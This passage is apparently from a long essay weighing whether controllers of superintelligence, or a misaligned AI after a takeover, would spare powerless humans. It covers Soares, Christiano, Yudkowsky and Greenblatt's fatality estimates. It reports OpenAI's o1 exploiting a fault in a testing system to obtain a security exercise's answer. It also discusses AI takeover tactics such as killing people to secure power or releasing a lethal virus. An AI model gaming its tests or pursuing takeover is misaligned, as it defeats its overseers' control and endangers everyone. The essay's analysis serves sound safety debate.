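Herd is optimistic about a ruler who is already secure, but much less hopeful about a world in which several groups control powerful AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024), he imagines AI systems that follow orders and can improve themselves. Any group could hide a factory underground or far from Earth, build better AI and weapons there, and attack before the others were ready. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off at peace. The first attack might decide the conflict, so nobody could count on a later chance to punish the attacker.

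Herd thinks a handful of governments with such an AI might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have, but not forever. He therefore expects the first group that has one to try to stop everyone else from getting one. The group might sabotage rival projects by hacking them, then watch for new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war.

Economic growth reduces the share of resources that a controller would have to give outsiders to support them, but it does not reduce the chance that someone will use the gift against the controller. Suppose a controller would give up a thousandth of everything they own so that outsiders could live well. After millionfold growth, keeping everyone at today's average would take only a millionth. But if the gift also raised the controller's chance of losing everything by more than about one in a thousand, the expected loss would be greater than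 what they were willing to give.

The diminishing returns that make the gift seem a small sacrifice also make losing power seem worse. On Drexler's assumption that each doubling of resources adds the same satisfaction, someone who gives up a thousandth of their resources loses about a seven-hundredth of the satisfaction that a doubling adds. Someone who falls from a million times an ordinary person's wealth to an ordinary person's wealth loses the satisfaction of twenty doublings. A controller who was only just willing to give up the thousandth would therefore refuse any gift that raised the chance of such a fall by more than about one in 14,000. The acceptable risk would be even lower if losing power also meant death.

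Competition between rulers can also use up any amount of resources, Herd's opponent argued. He said rulers who spend on ordinary people will lose to rulers who spend everything on the contest, so the winners will probably be those who care least. Herd replied that such intense competition would be short-lived, because nobody can pile up weapons forever without using them. Even during it, he said, 1% of a fast-growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. Diverting even a little might seem reckless to rivals who expected a decisive war within months, but Herd's 1% would become much easier to spare if they settled into a stable truce.

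Controllers might also hold back growth. *Harry Waterman's Shortform* suggests that people who seek power may restrain the changes AI could bring, to preserve the kind of world in which they are on top. A ruler who feared new technology, or settlements too far away to supervise, might keep the economy small on purpose, and then the enormous wealth that makes kindness cheap would never arrive.

### Gifts of comfort and gifts of power

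A frightened controller could still be generous with gifts that nobody could use against it. Food, medical care, housing and entertainment make people better off without helping them build a rival AI. But computer chips, factories and unrestricted access to a superintelligence would give outsiders some power of their own, and so would the right to organise or to vote on how the controllers use their AI. Controllers who cared about the outsiders but did not trust them might provide the first kind of gift lavishly and refuse the second altogether.

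The line between the two is not always clear. A laboratory that makes medicines might also be able to make a biological weapon, and a private spacecraft could be used to ram something. Even Scott Alexander's moon might worry a controller, because it would be a good place to hide a factory. Controllers could avoid some of these risks by offering services instead of equipment. The superintelligence could treat a patient without handing over the laboratory, or run a household's robots while refusing any request to build weapons or better AI.

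This would limit the outsiders' freedom, even if they were very comfortable. Someone might own a moon but not be allowed to leave it, or to build on it without permission. Controllers might also have to monitor private conversations for planned attacks. Herd expects that preventing new weapons would take closer monitoring as factories and computers shrink and spread into space. He thinks AI and better sensors are making surveillance on that scale increasingly realistic. A modest life on Earth might therefore be more private than a lavish one in space.

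### During the struggle and after it

A controller who feared the outsiders could disarm and watch them, or could kill them. Once a superintelligence had secured control, neither option would take much of the controller's resources, so the choice would depend on how much danger remained. If watching people left only a negligible chance of revolt, even slight altruism would favour letting them live. Herd emphasises how much force the ruler would need to put down resistance. After a complete victory the ruler should need very little, because outsiders are assumed to have no means of resisting.

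Better surveillance could make cruelty less useful. According to The New York Review of Books, Russian serf owners punished their serfs less often than American slaveholders punished slaves, but more severely, to warn others. The nobles were a tiny minority who were rarely present, and they probably relied on terror partly because they could not watch everyone. A superintelligence that noticed every plot could stop the plotters without frightening everyone else. It could also distinguish plotters from people who were only complaining, whom a less well-informed ruler might punish too.

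During the struggle, the controllers might not have these advantages yet. They would not know who was secretly building an AI, and would have little time to find out. They might destroy a rival's data centres without meaning to kill anybody, but hospitals and food supplies could depend on the same computers and power stations. A nuclear-armed government might also retaliate. Being harmless would not protect ordinary people from attacks aimed at someone else.

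The controllers would also have reason to fear their own allies. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson theorize that a ruler stays in power with the support of a "winning coalition". During a takeover this might include engineers and military officers, whom the leader would have to reward. Forethought warned in its study of coups that machines could later replace even a ruler's close allies. The allies could see this coming and move against the leader while they were still needed, and the leader, fearing this, could strike first. The fear would have some basis, since dictators have more often fallen to members of their own regimes than to popular revolts.

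Rulers might still be afraid after they had won. Joseph Stalin had defeated his main rivals in the Communist Party by 1929, but his deadliest purges came in 1937 and 1938. He may have believed he was still in danger, and he had no reliable way to check. A group that controlled a superintelligence could ask it for an honest estimate of the risk, and a reassuring answer might prevent such a purge. But people who had just survived a struggle full of hidden weapons and broken promises might not believe the answer, or might decide that even a one-in-a-million risk was too high.

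The struggle would also come before the economy had grown much, when kindness would take the largest share of the resources that the controllers also wanted for defence. Herd expects the transition could be rough even if the eventual outcome is good. He cares mainly about the long run, but people who died in the first few years would not benefit from a ruler who became kind later. Keeping everyone alive at a basic standard would cost far less than giving them lavish lives and would give outsiders little they could use as a weapon, so even frightened controllers might do it if they cared enough.

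## The case that charity would lose to other motives

Controllers who felt perfectly safe would still want things besides the welfare of outsiders, and some of those wants could make outsiders' lives worse. A LessWrong commenter raised this objection to Scott Alexander's moons in 2026. The commenter argued that powerful people have other small urges besides charity, including an urge to lord it over others, and that a huge gap in power would bring out that urge more than the charitable one. Some outsiders would end up in pleasant zones run by charitable people, but many others would live under less kind people.

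Other pessimists argue that rulers have needed ordinary people until now, and doubt that charity could replace that need even if no one is cruel. Charity has never had to support a whole population by itself.

### Small motives can be cruel as well as kind

A superintelligence would make it easy to dominate people as well as to help them. Today a person who enjoys humiliating others has to find victims who can't leave, and risks losing friends or going to prison. Someone who controlled a superintelligence would risk neither. A wish to help or hurt others that is too weak to affect anyone's behaviour now could therefore affect it a great deal later. Bostrom and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their argument to aims that nobody directly opposes.

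Herd answers that nearly everyone wishes others more good than ill, so a controller would treat others kindly. This assumes the stronger wish cancels out the weaker one, but one person can act on both by treating different people differently. A controller might pay for everyone to live comfortably and also keep a million people as servants who must obey every order and flatter on demand. Those servants would be mistreated even if the controller felt far more goodwill than malice overall.

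However, a million people is only one in 8,000 of the world's population, and ten such controllers would hold one in 800. Nobody has time to bully more than a few thousand people in person, so if controllers want power over people face to face, that desire has diminishing returns, as the desire for houses does, and most outsiders would escape it. If they instead enjoy standing above everyone else, every outsider would be affected. Experiments on spite and rank give some idea of how common each desire is.

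Another LessWrong commenter expected something worse than servitude, because power seems to make people sadistic and regimes are often more brutal than their aims require. The commenter worried that a ruler with total power might not be satisfied with killing enemies, even though that would easily end the threat. Future technology could also make suffering more intense and longer-lasting than torture can today. If so, the harm in a few zones with cruel rulers could outweigh the good in many zones with generous ones.

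The commenter's example was Maximilien Robespierre, who spoke against the death penalty in 1791 and was a leader of the Terror two years later. He is a poor test of what secure power does to people, because revolutionary France was at war and he feared enemies at home. Herd could blame fear and competition for the change in him.

Rulers who mean well can also do harm. Herd's opponent in the LessWrong debate imagined a ruler who was determined to help everybody but was guided by an ideology or a religion. That ruler might force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to create the "New Soviet Man", the selfless citizen whom Soviet leaders hoped to produce. The ruler would feel charitable and might spend lavishly on the people harmed.

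The opponent also asked why a rich ruler would favour existing, imperfect humans over all other creatures. A superintelligence could make new creatures that were easier to love, or the ruler could pick some of the outsiders and discard the rest. A ruler altruistic enough to pay for everyone's comfort might therefore still spend the money on somebody else.

### Ten separate zones or one shared fund

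The harm a few bad controllers could do depends on whether they have outsiders of their own to rule. Suppose there are ten controllers with equal resources, and 8 billion outsiders. Three are kind enough to provide outsiders with good lives, five are indifferent, and two enjoy domination.

In the first case, no controller rules any particular outsiders. Any controller can pay into a shared fund that supports all outsiders, and nobody can block the payments or harm the recipients. The three kind controllers pay, the other seven contribute nothing, and all 8 billion people live well. If two of the three lost interest, the third could still support everyone, provided the economy had grown enough. The most generous controller therefore sets the living standard for the whole world.

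Now suppose that each controller rules 800 million people and nobody interferes in anyone else's zone. The three kind rulers look after 2.4 billion people. Another 4 billion get nothing, because their rulers don't care what happens to them, and 1.6 billion live under rulers who enjoy having power over them. Even if the kindest ruler became ten times as generous, nobody outside that ruler's zone would benefit, and the two worst rulers would still each decide the fate of 800 million people.

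In an intermediate case, rulers keep their zones but let in gifts, or let people leave, if they have no reason to object. The five indifferent rulers would have no reason to object.

| Arrangement | People living well | People neglected | People dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fund | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Closed zones | 2.4 billion | 4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Zones open to gifts or emigration unless the ruler objects | 6.4 billion | 0 | 1.6 billion |

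The third arrangement would cost little. After millionfold growth, the three kind controllers could keep 6.4 billion people at today's average living standard for less than three millionths of what they own. Opening the borders would help neglected people far more than any increase in already kind rulers' generosity.

It would do nothing for the people who needed it most, because a ruler who enjoys commanding people has to stop them from leaving. The two worst zones would therefore stay closed. The kind controllers could offer to buy the inhabitants' freedom. Britain did something similar when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833 and paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. But those owners mostly kept slaves for profit, so money could compensate them. Someone who already had more wealth than they could use and kept people for the pleasure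 of ruling them would have little reason to sell. The payments might even encourage other controllers to capture or create people to sell.

Dividing the world into separate zones would also make it more likely that some people suffer terribly, but less likely that everyone does. If Herd's 1–10% chance of a truly horrible outcome applied independently to each of ten rulers, the probability of at least one horrible zone would be between about 10% and 65%. The average share of people living in such zones would still be 1–10%, so an outsider who cared only about their own prospects would have no reason to prefer either arrangement.

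The pessimistic commenter assumed that there would be zones without arguing for it, but the assumption is reasonable. Today's countries are already more like zones than like the shared fund, because foreign donors can feed people in another country only if its government lets them in. If the controllers were heads of state, each would start with their own population. A shared fund would require them to agree that none of them owns any of the outsiders, and to enforce that agreement against any controller who broke it.

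David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, described a similar problem to 80,000 Hours using the example of monkeys living in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified city government that valued monkeys could protect the forest. If the city instead grew one plot at a time, somebody would eventually live beside the forest, have more children and want that land. Most residents might wish the monkeys well, but the neighbour would have the strongest reason to act.

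### Why being needed has protected people

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (also published as *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*), Rudolf Laine gives three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. First, the Enlightenment changed people's morals and gave more weight to the individual. Second, societies became rich enough to help the poor without going bankrupt, and technology gave them better ways to help, such as effective medicine. Third, states found that free, educated and prosperous citizens made them stronger.

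Laine expects AI to have complicated effects on the first reason, strengthen the second and remove the third. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide people's dinner because they want to earn money, whether or not they are benevolent. Laine thinks something similar has been true of governments since the Industrial Revolution, but that once AI can replace human labour, people will have to rely on benevolence.

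In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to companies as well as governments. Technology companies offer free meals and do their employees' laundry because they compete for scarce skills. Drago and Laine note that parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer needed educated workers would have no financial reason to pay for those teachers.

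History offers some support for this account. Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on how metals changed ancient societies. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of eighteenth-century Prussia, which began educating its people because armies with muskets needed soldiers with some schooling. The elite resisted, but military competition forced them to accept it. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in public education.

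Duvenaud sums up the idea as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He thinks people also owe some everyday freedoms to their usefulness. When forest fires threatened the Canadian province of New Brunswick in 2025, the authorities banned people from walking in the woods but let industry keep working there. He also believes Canada's Covid lockdowns would have lasted longer if the economy had not needed people back at work, though that is harder to check.

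Rulers have often treated people terribly even while depending on them. Owners refused to free their slaves and serfs because they needed their labour. The Khmer Rouge relied on forced labour to grow rice, yet around a fifth of Cambodians died in less than four years of their rule. Being needed has protected people well mainly when rulers wanted skilled and willing work, which is hard to get by threats, or when workers could take their skills elsewhere.

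Laine recognises part of this. Feudal rulers did best by taking as much as they could from peasants without killing them, whereas people replaced by AI would be "less a resource to be mined and more just irrelevant". That might be an improvement for a serf, but the citizens of a rich democracy have much more to lose, because their governments' need for them has helped to give them schools and political rights. The argument from usefulness therefore gives good reason to expect outsiders to lose those benefits, but no reason to expect controllers to hurt them for the sake of it.

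### Whether moral values could replace usefulness

Laine's first reason, the moral change that came with the Enlightenment, would not disappear as soon as machines took over the work. The controllers would probably have grown up in societies that condemn letting people starve. But it is unclear how much those values depend on the conditions that helped them spread.

Drago and Laine believe that material incentives shape societies in the long run, though they accept that culture and institutions are powerful too. They rely on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that people's values have changed along with their technology. Most farming societies were strict hierarchies dominated by men, and more egalitarian values spread when industry began to reward educated workers and free markets. If Morris is right, values that became popular because they made states strong might weaken once they stopped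 doing so.

A LessWrong commenter used the enslavement of Africans as an example. European Christians had long been reluctant to enslave one another, but when colonies in the Americas made forced labour hugely profitable, they came up with religious justifications for enslaving Africans. The commenter suspected that people who controlled superintelligence would find similarly self-serving reasons to abandon those they did not need.

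Britain's abolition of slavery suggests that values can sometimes outweigh incentives. Taxpayers gave up a great deal of money to end a practice that still enriched many influential people. Kindness to outsiders would cost the controllers of superintelligence a far smaller share of what they had. However, Parliament was also under pressure from a huge public campaign and a revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica. Outsiders could not back their moral case with either kind of pressure.

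### How indifferent controllers might behave

Outsiders could starve without anyone deciding that they should. Drago and Laine imagine some owners using the machine economy to settle Mars or excavate the oceans, and others using it for their own pleasure. Companies would trade land, energy and computing power with one another, and ordinary people would gradually stop being customers because they had no income. Much of the economy might eventually run without selling them anything.

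Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people lose influence but may still be wealthy, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous. Outsiders would have no secure claim to property, so gifts from the controllers might be the only thing keeping them out of absolute disempowerment.

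Drago and Laine's argument about incentives does not show that the controllers would never support outsiders. It applies best to states and companies whose rivals will overtake them if they spend money on people who bring in nothing. A group that had defeated all its rivals could spend money on outsiders without that risk. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might leave people alive and materially well-off even after they had lost all their power. But they reply that greed has no natural stopping point, since tensions between countries have risen even though the world is richer than ever. They also think that anyone without power should worry about how long such an arrangement would last. The point about greed leaves open whether the controllers would give the little that outsiders needed, because greedy people can still be slightly generous.

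Laine also cites the book *The Great Leveler*, according to which large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, the collapse of states and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. This suggests that the powerful rarely give up much of their power voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that they would refuse to make small gifts, because a controller could support every outsider and keep almost all of its advantage over them.

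Indifference becomes more dangerous when unneeded people occupy something the powerful want. Herd's opponent gave the example of Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need but whose land it took. Duvenaud imagines a future family living in luxury on an acre of land. Their neighbours come to consider this "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings whom they think more deserving. The neighbours might sincerely believe that evicting the family was moral.

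Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, objected that the Earth holds a negligible part of the resources available in space, so there would be little reason to squeeze people off it. Duvenaud conceded that he could not decisively explain why humans couldn't keep a small share of the economy forever. But he argued that they would be very vulnerable, because they would not understand the economy that supported them and the beings running it might not think humans deserved to do well. Outsiders would also be very vulnerable if the group controlling superintelligence stopped paying attention to them.

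### What welfare recipients and prisoners can tell us

The commenter who predicted cruel zones was replying to someone who had pointed out that states already keep alive people they could presumably manage without, such as welfare recipients and criminals. The commenter answered that the powerful still need the powerless as workers and soldiers. The other person replied that this missed the point, which was about people who were neither.

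Some welfare recipients are more useful than this suggests. An unemployed person may have a job again next year, and a child in a poor family may grow up to be an engineer. Drago and Laine say that safety nets make an economy more productive, because people take more risks, such as starting a business, when failure will not ruin them. A government that cared only about tax revenue might therefore still pay for safety nets.

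Pensioners are a better test, since most will never work again. But they can vote, and most younger voters hope to live long enough to collect a pension. Voters have a similar reason to support disability benefits, because anyone might have an accident or a disabled child. Taxpayers who support these programmes are partly buying insurance for themselves and their families, and so are the officials who run them.

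A controller who feared expulsion from the group might want outsiders to live well as insurance, but would also have more reason to hoard resources for the coming struggle. A secure controller would not need that insurance, because there would be no risk of becoming an outsider.

The care that prisoners receive is harder to explain by self-interest. Few voters expect to go to prison, and most American states do not let people vote while serving a sentence for a serious crime. Even so, American courts require the authorities to feed prisoners and treat their serious illnesses. Moral conviction probably explains much of this, but prisoners also depend on lawyers who bring cases, judges whom the government obeys, and relatives who can vote. Prison conditions are often grim even in rich countries, which suggests that the public's concern is limited.

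Nazi Germany shows what can happen when a government regards dependent people as a burden and their defenders have little power. The regime called disabled people "useless eaters" and killed about 70,000 patients, many of them from psychiatric hospitals, in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941. Relatives and clergy protested, and after the Catholic bishop Clemens August von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon, Hitler ordered the gassings to stop, probably to keep public support during the war. Staff went on killing patients less openly, with drugs and starvation. The Nazis were driven by a hateful ideology as well as by cost, not by simple indifference. Still, what little protection the patients had came from people whose cooperation the regime needed, and a group that controlled superintelligence would not need anyone else's cooperation.

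Self-interest doesn't fully explain what governments do for people they don't need. Rich countries also send some aid to foreigners who can't vote in their elections. This aid is a small share of national income, but slightly altruistic people would need to give only a small share once the economy has grown enough. Welfare and aid are therefore reasonable evidence that many people with some power care at least a little about strangers.

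Welfare states are weaker evidence about how a small group would behave. A welfare state combines the mild concern of millions of voters and taxpayers, and callous people usually lose the vote or have to pay their taxes anyway. If ten people controlled a superintelligence, nothing would make the callous ones contribute. That would hardly matter if the group helped everyone through a shared fund, but if each member ruled a separate zone, a callous member's refusal could ruin the lives of everyone in their zone.

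## The parallel argument that a misaligned AI might spare humanity

In the cases discussed so far, humans decide how to treat the outsiders. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, the AI would decide, and all of humanity would be outsiders. Researchers have argued for years about whether a misaligned AI would leave people alive. The optimists also rely on the point that kindness would take only a tiny share of the controller's resources. An AI that owned the cosmic endowment could spare humanity by giving up perhaps a billionth of what it had, much less than the millionth that human controllers might give up. The dispute is mostly about survival, though, and few of the optimists expect people to live lavishly.

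### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the pessimistic case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that a superintelligence that neither liked nor hated people would kill them as a side effect of using the resources they depend on. Those resources include the energy in plants and animals. By a rough figure that Soares said he had not checked for years, burning a square metre of living matter releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI might also surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, to capture its energy, and the Earth would go dark and freeze.

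Soares also argued that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone even if the Earth had nothing worth taking. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. He thought an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all forever. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person fed.

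When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around. Soares accepted that an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them. But he thought that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend.

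### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by avoiding a delay. Machines that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the Earth's climate, which Christiano thought was more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere. Keeping the planet habitable might slow the AI down by about a month.

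The expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but a month's delay would lose the AI only a tiny share of those it could otherwise get to. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the loss at about one part in a trillion. This assumes that the AI values later resources as much as immediate ones. An AI that valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose almost 1% of the total from a month's delay, which is billions of times more.

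If sparing people takes so few resources, Christiano argued, the AI's decision will depend on whether it has even a tiny preference for or against them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He suspected that most minds have messy, complicated preferences, and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it.

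Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He worried most about war between powerful AI systems. If all of them expanded a few days more slowly, they would lose almost nothing, but one that fell a few days behind its rivals might lose nearly everything. He also thought that a weaker AI might kill people to win power, and that some AIs might be impatient or dislike humans. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he worried less about long fights over resources.

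### Whether an AI would have any kindness in it

In another exchange that year, Christiano defined kindness narrowly, as a willingness to spend some of one's resources helping existing, weaker beings get what they want. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on this. People kill cows for meat, but they would not kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thought Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, seemed confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

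Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for example, and they used empathy to predict what others would do. Christiano used the same list to argue against him. If so many different things can make a mind kinder, an AI's development will probably include some others. For instance, developers train AI to imitate the writing of people who are often kind, and to behave well towards its users.

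Christiano thought the best counterargument was that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever. If it had kept optimising them as they became more intelligent, they might eventually have lost their kindness. Developers do keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, but Christiano thought this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

Soares maintained that intelligence does not by itself produce kindness, and he doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a weak preference about humans might likewise use its resources on some improved version of them instead. Christiano replied that when ordinary people want to help someone, they notice if that person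 hates the proposed help and try something else.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took Soares's side for a different reason. He expected that after enough reflection he might stop giving special weight to beings alive today and care just as much about minds that could exist instead. An AI could change in a similar way and replace people while still believing it was being kind. Herd's opponent had the same worry about a human ruler who could create beings that were easier to love.

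The exchange made Soares a little more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred. Neither side had direct evidence, since nobody has seen what a superintelligence values. Christiano's single example of a kind species can't support a precise estimate, but it is a good reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness at all.

### Why Bernard Arnault will not send $77

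Yudkowsky took on a cruder form of optimism in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development had claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. To estimate what this would cost an AI, one can divide the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance. With r as the Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth is:

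πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would therefore give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its income. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would never miss it. (A real gap might cost somewhat more, because the Sun is a wide disc and the Earth keeps moving around it.)

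Yudkowsky later explained that he was not calling Arnault mean, as many readers had thought. Arnault can easily spend $77 on something he wants, and he has done good with his money. In 2019 his family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. But the size of his fortune gives him no reason to spend any of it on a goal he does not share. Bostrom and colleagues had made the same point about their planner, who would never protect farm animals without at least some concern for them. Yudkowsky's comparison defeats the argument that an AI would spare humanity simply because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. It does not answer Christiano, who thinks an AI would probably have some concern for people. Yudkowsky has other arguments against Christiano's view, which he deliberately kept out of the essay.

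He also considered whether people could pay for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. But the proof assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land, and gains from trade did not save horses once cars were cheaper. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it that much and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could probably use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than people could.

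*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for trade. In its model, a greedy, misaligned superintelligence chooses between trading with humans and robbing them. People can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing to steal, so a patient AI does better by paying them in advance. People fare worse when they can't punish the AI for misbehaving, and worse still when they can't leave. The threat would not work if the AI no longer wanted anything they produced.

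An AI whose goals could be met with a few gigawatts of power would not need to take the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building such an AI, because customers pay for AI that works tenaciously on hard problems. His example was OpenAI's o1. During a computer security exercise in 2024, the program that o1 had to break into failed to start. The model used a fault in the testing system to start a new copy of the program and make it reveal the answer. This shows persistence on a task, but it is only weak evidence about what an AI would do with a star's energy.

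### Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the chances in more detail in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AIs took over, he expected about 50% of people to die and put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also thought that moderate disagreements about these numbers should not change what anyone does, because humanity would lose control of its future either way.

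Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual, to include changing people without their informed consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. Uploading someone counts as death if they would still object after thinking it over, but not if they agreed or would come to accept it. He defines extinction as a takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. It would not count as extinction if people freely chose to become something no longer human.

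Soares counts people as dead if an AI destroys their bodies, even if it keeps copies of their minds to run later. One critic complained that he was misleading the public, since most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who ends up with the galaxies. Soares denied this, because he thought humanity had no plausible future that avoided what he would call death.

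Greenblatt describes three ways an AI takeover could cause mass death. AIs might kill people to seize or keep power. Their industry might make the Earth uninhabitable. Or they might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because humans featured heavily in their training.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
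| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not caused extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about another 25% and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

Kindness matters most for the deaths from the AIs' industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would take well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough, so the chance of both is about 70%. He then lowers the expected deaths slightly,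 because the AIs might not want to expand quickly, and because there is perhaps a 30% chance that they would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources.

AIs with a small motive to spare humanity might still not do so if they were impatient or racing one another, or they might simply never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing small priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to their other work. A company might sincerely prefer that a rare beetle survive and still build over its last habitat because nobody was responsible for checking. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial project might do better, but he is not sure.

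A small motive to spare humanity also might not save the Earth. Greenblatt expects that preserving the whole planet would take more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled, though still probably less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI trying to save resources could therefore choose the shelter or the uploads, and many people would regard either as a catastrophe.

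One LessWrong commenter doubted that an AI would keep anyone in a physical body. He assumed that each person would need about 100 times their own weight in supporting material. If an AI turned that material into the best possible computer, it could do as much in one second as all of today's computers could in about 3 billion years. Still, the material for 8 billion people would be only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. Whether an AI that cared slightly about people would consider the share of resources it gave up or the absolute amount is a separate dispute.

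Even quite strong kindness might not prevent deaths during the takeover. Some commenters thought an AI only a little more capable than humanity would have good reason to release a lethal virus, because survivors could fire missiles or build a rival AI. Human coup leaders usually limit the bloodshed, but they want a population to rule. Greenblatt replied that this is not always why coups are bloodless, since rulers of countries that live on mineral wealth need few of their citizens. An AI gradually gaining power might also avoid mass killing, which would provoke a stronger response.

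### Payment from aliens and other distant parties

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. In the simplest version, the reward comes through ordinary trade. The AI might expect to meet aliens one day who would trade something for living humans or stored scans of their brains. Soares agrees that an AI would plausibly sell such scans, and that people might end up in an alien zoo.

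Other versions involve parties that could never meet. Suppose people on a planet too far away to contact built a superintelligence and kept control of it. They could use some of their resources to make things that misaligned AIs want, in exchange for those AIs sparing the people in their power. Neither side could check on the other, but each could try to work out what the other would do. This is called acausal trade. An AI might also be generous because it regarded its choice as evidence of how similar minds elsewhere would choose.

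Christiano also mentioned that humans who had kept control of AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that really had taken over, unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, might spare humanity in case it was being tested.

Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on this kind of trade. In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on LessWrong, he later gave about a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough about humans to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a sufficient incentive, as long as the AIs took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered them more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, almost exactly his original figure for a small motive.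 Without trade, it would be only 35%. He accepts that the two are correlated, since both are more likely if kindness is common among intelligent beings. By then he had also become slightly more pessimistic, and had raised to 35% his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people.

Soares argues that distant benefactors would have countless other things to spend their resources on, and might prefer giant gold obelisks to the survival of one particular species. Greenblatt replies that a tiny fraction of them could provide all the resources needed, even if the rest had other priorities. The same reasoning applies to the human controllers, among whom one donor is enough if nobody objects.

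Even a willing buyer might not want people to go on living as they do now. One commenter suggested that an AI would do best to scan everyone and store the scans, because it could sell them to the widest range of buyers. Some buyers might want humans as curiosities, and others might prefer an untouched copy to people who had spent millions of years in captivity. Greenblatt expected buyers to care mainly about what the people themselves wanted. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

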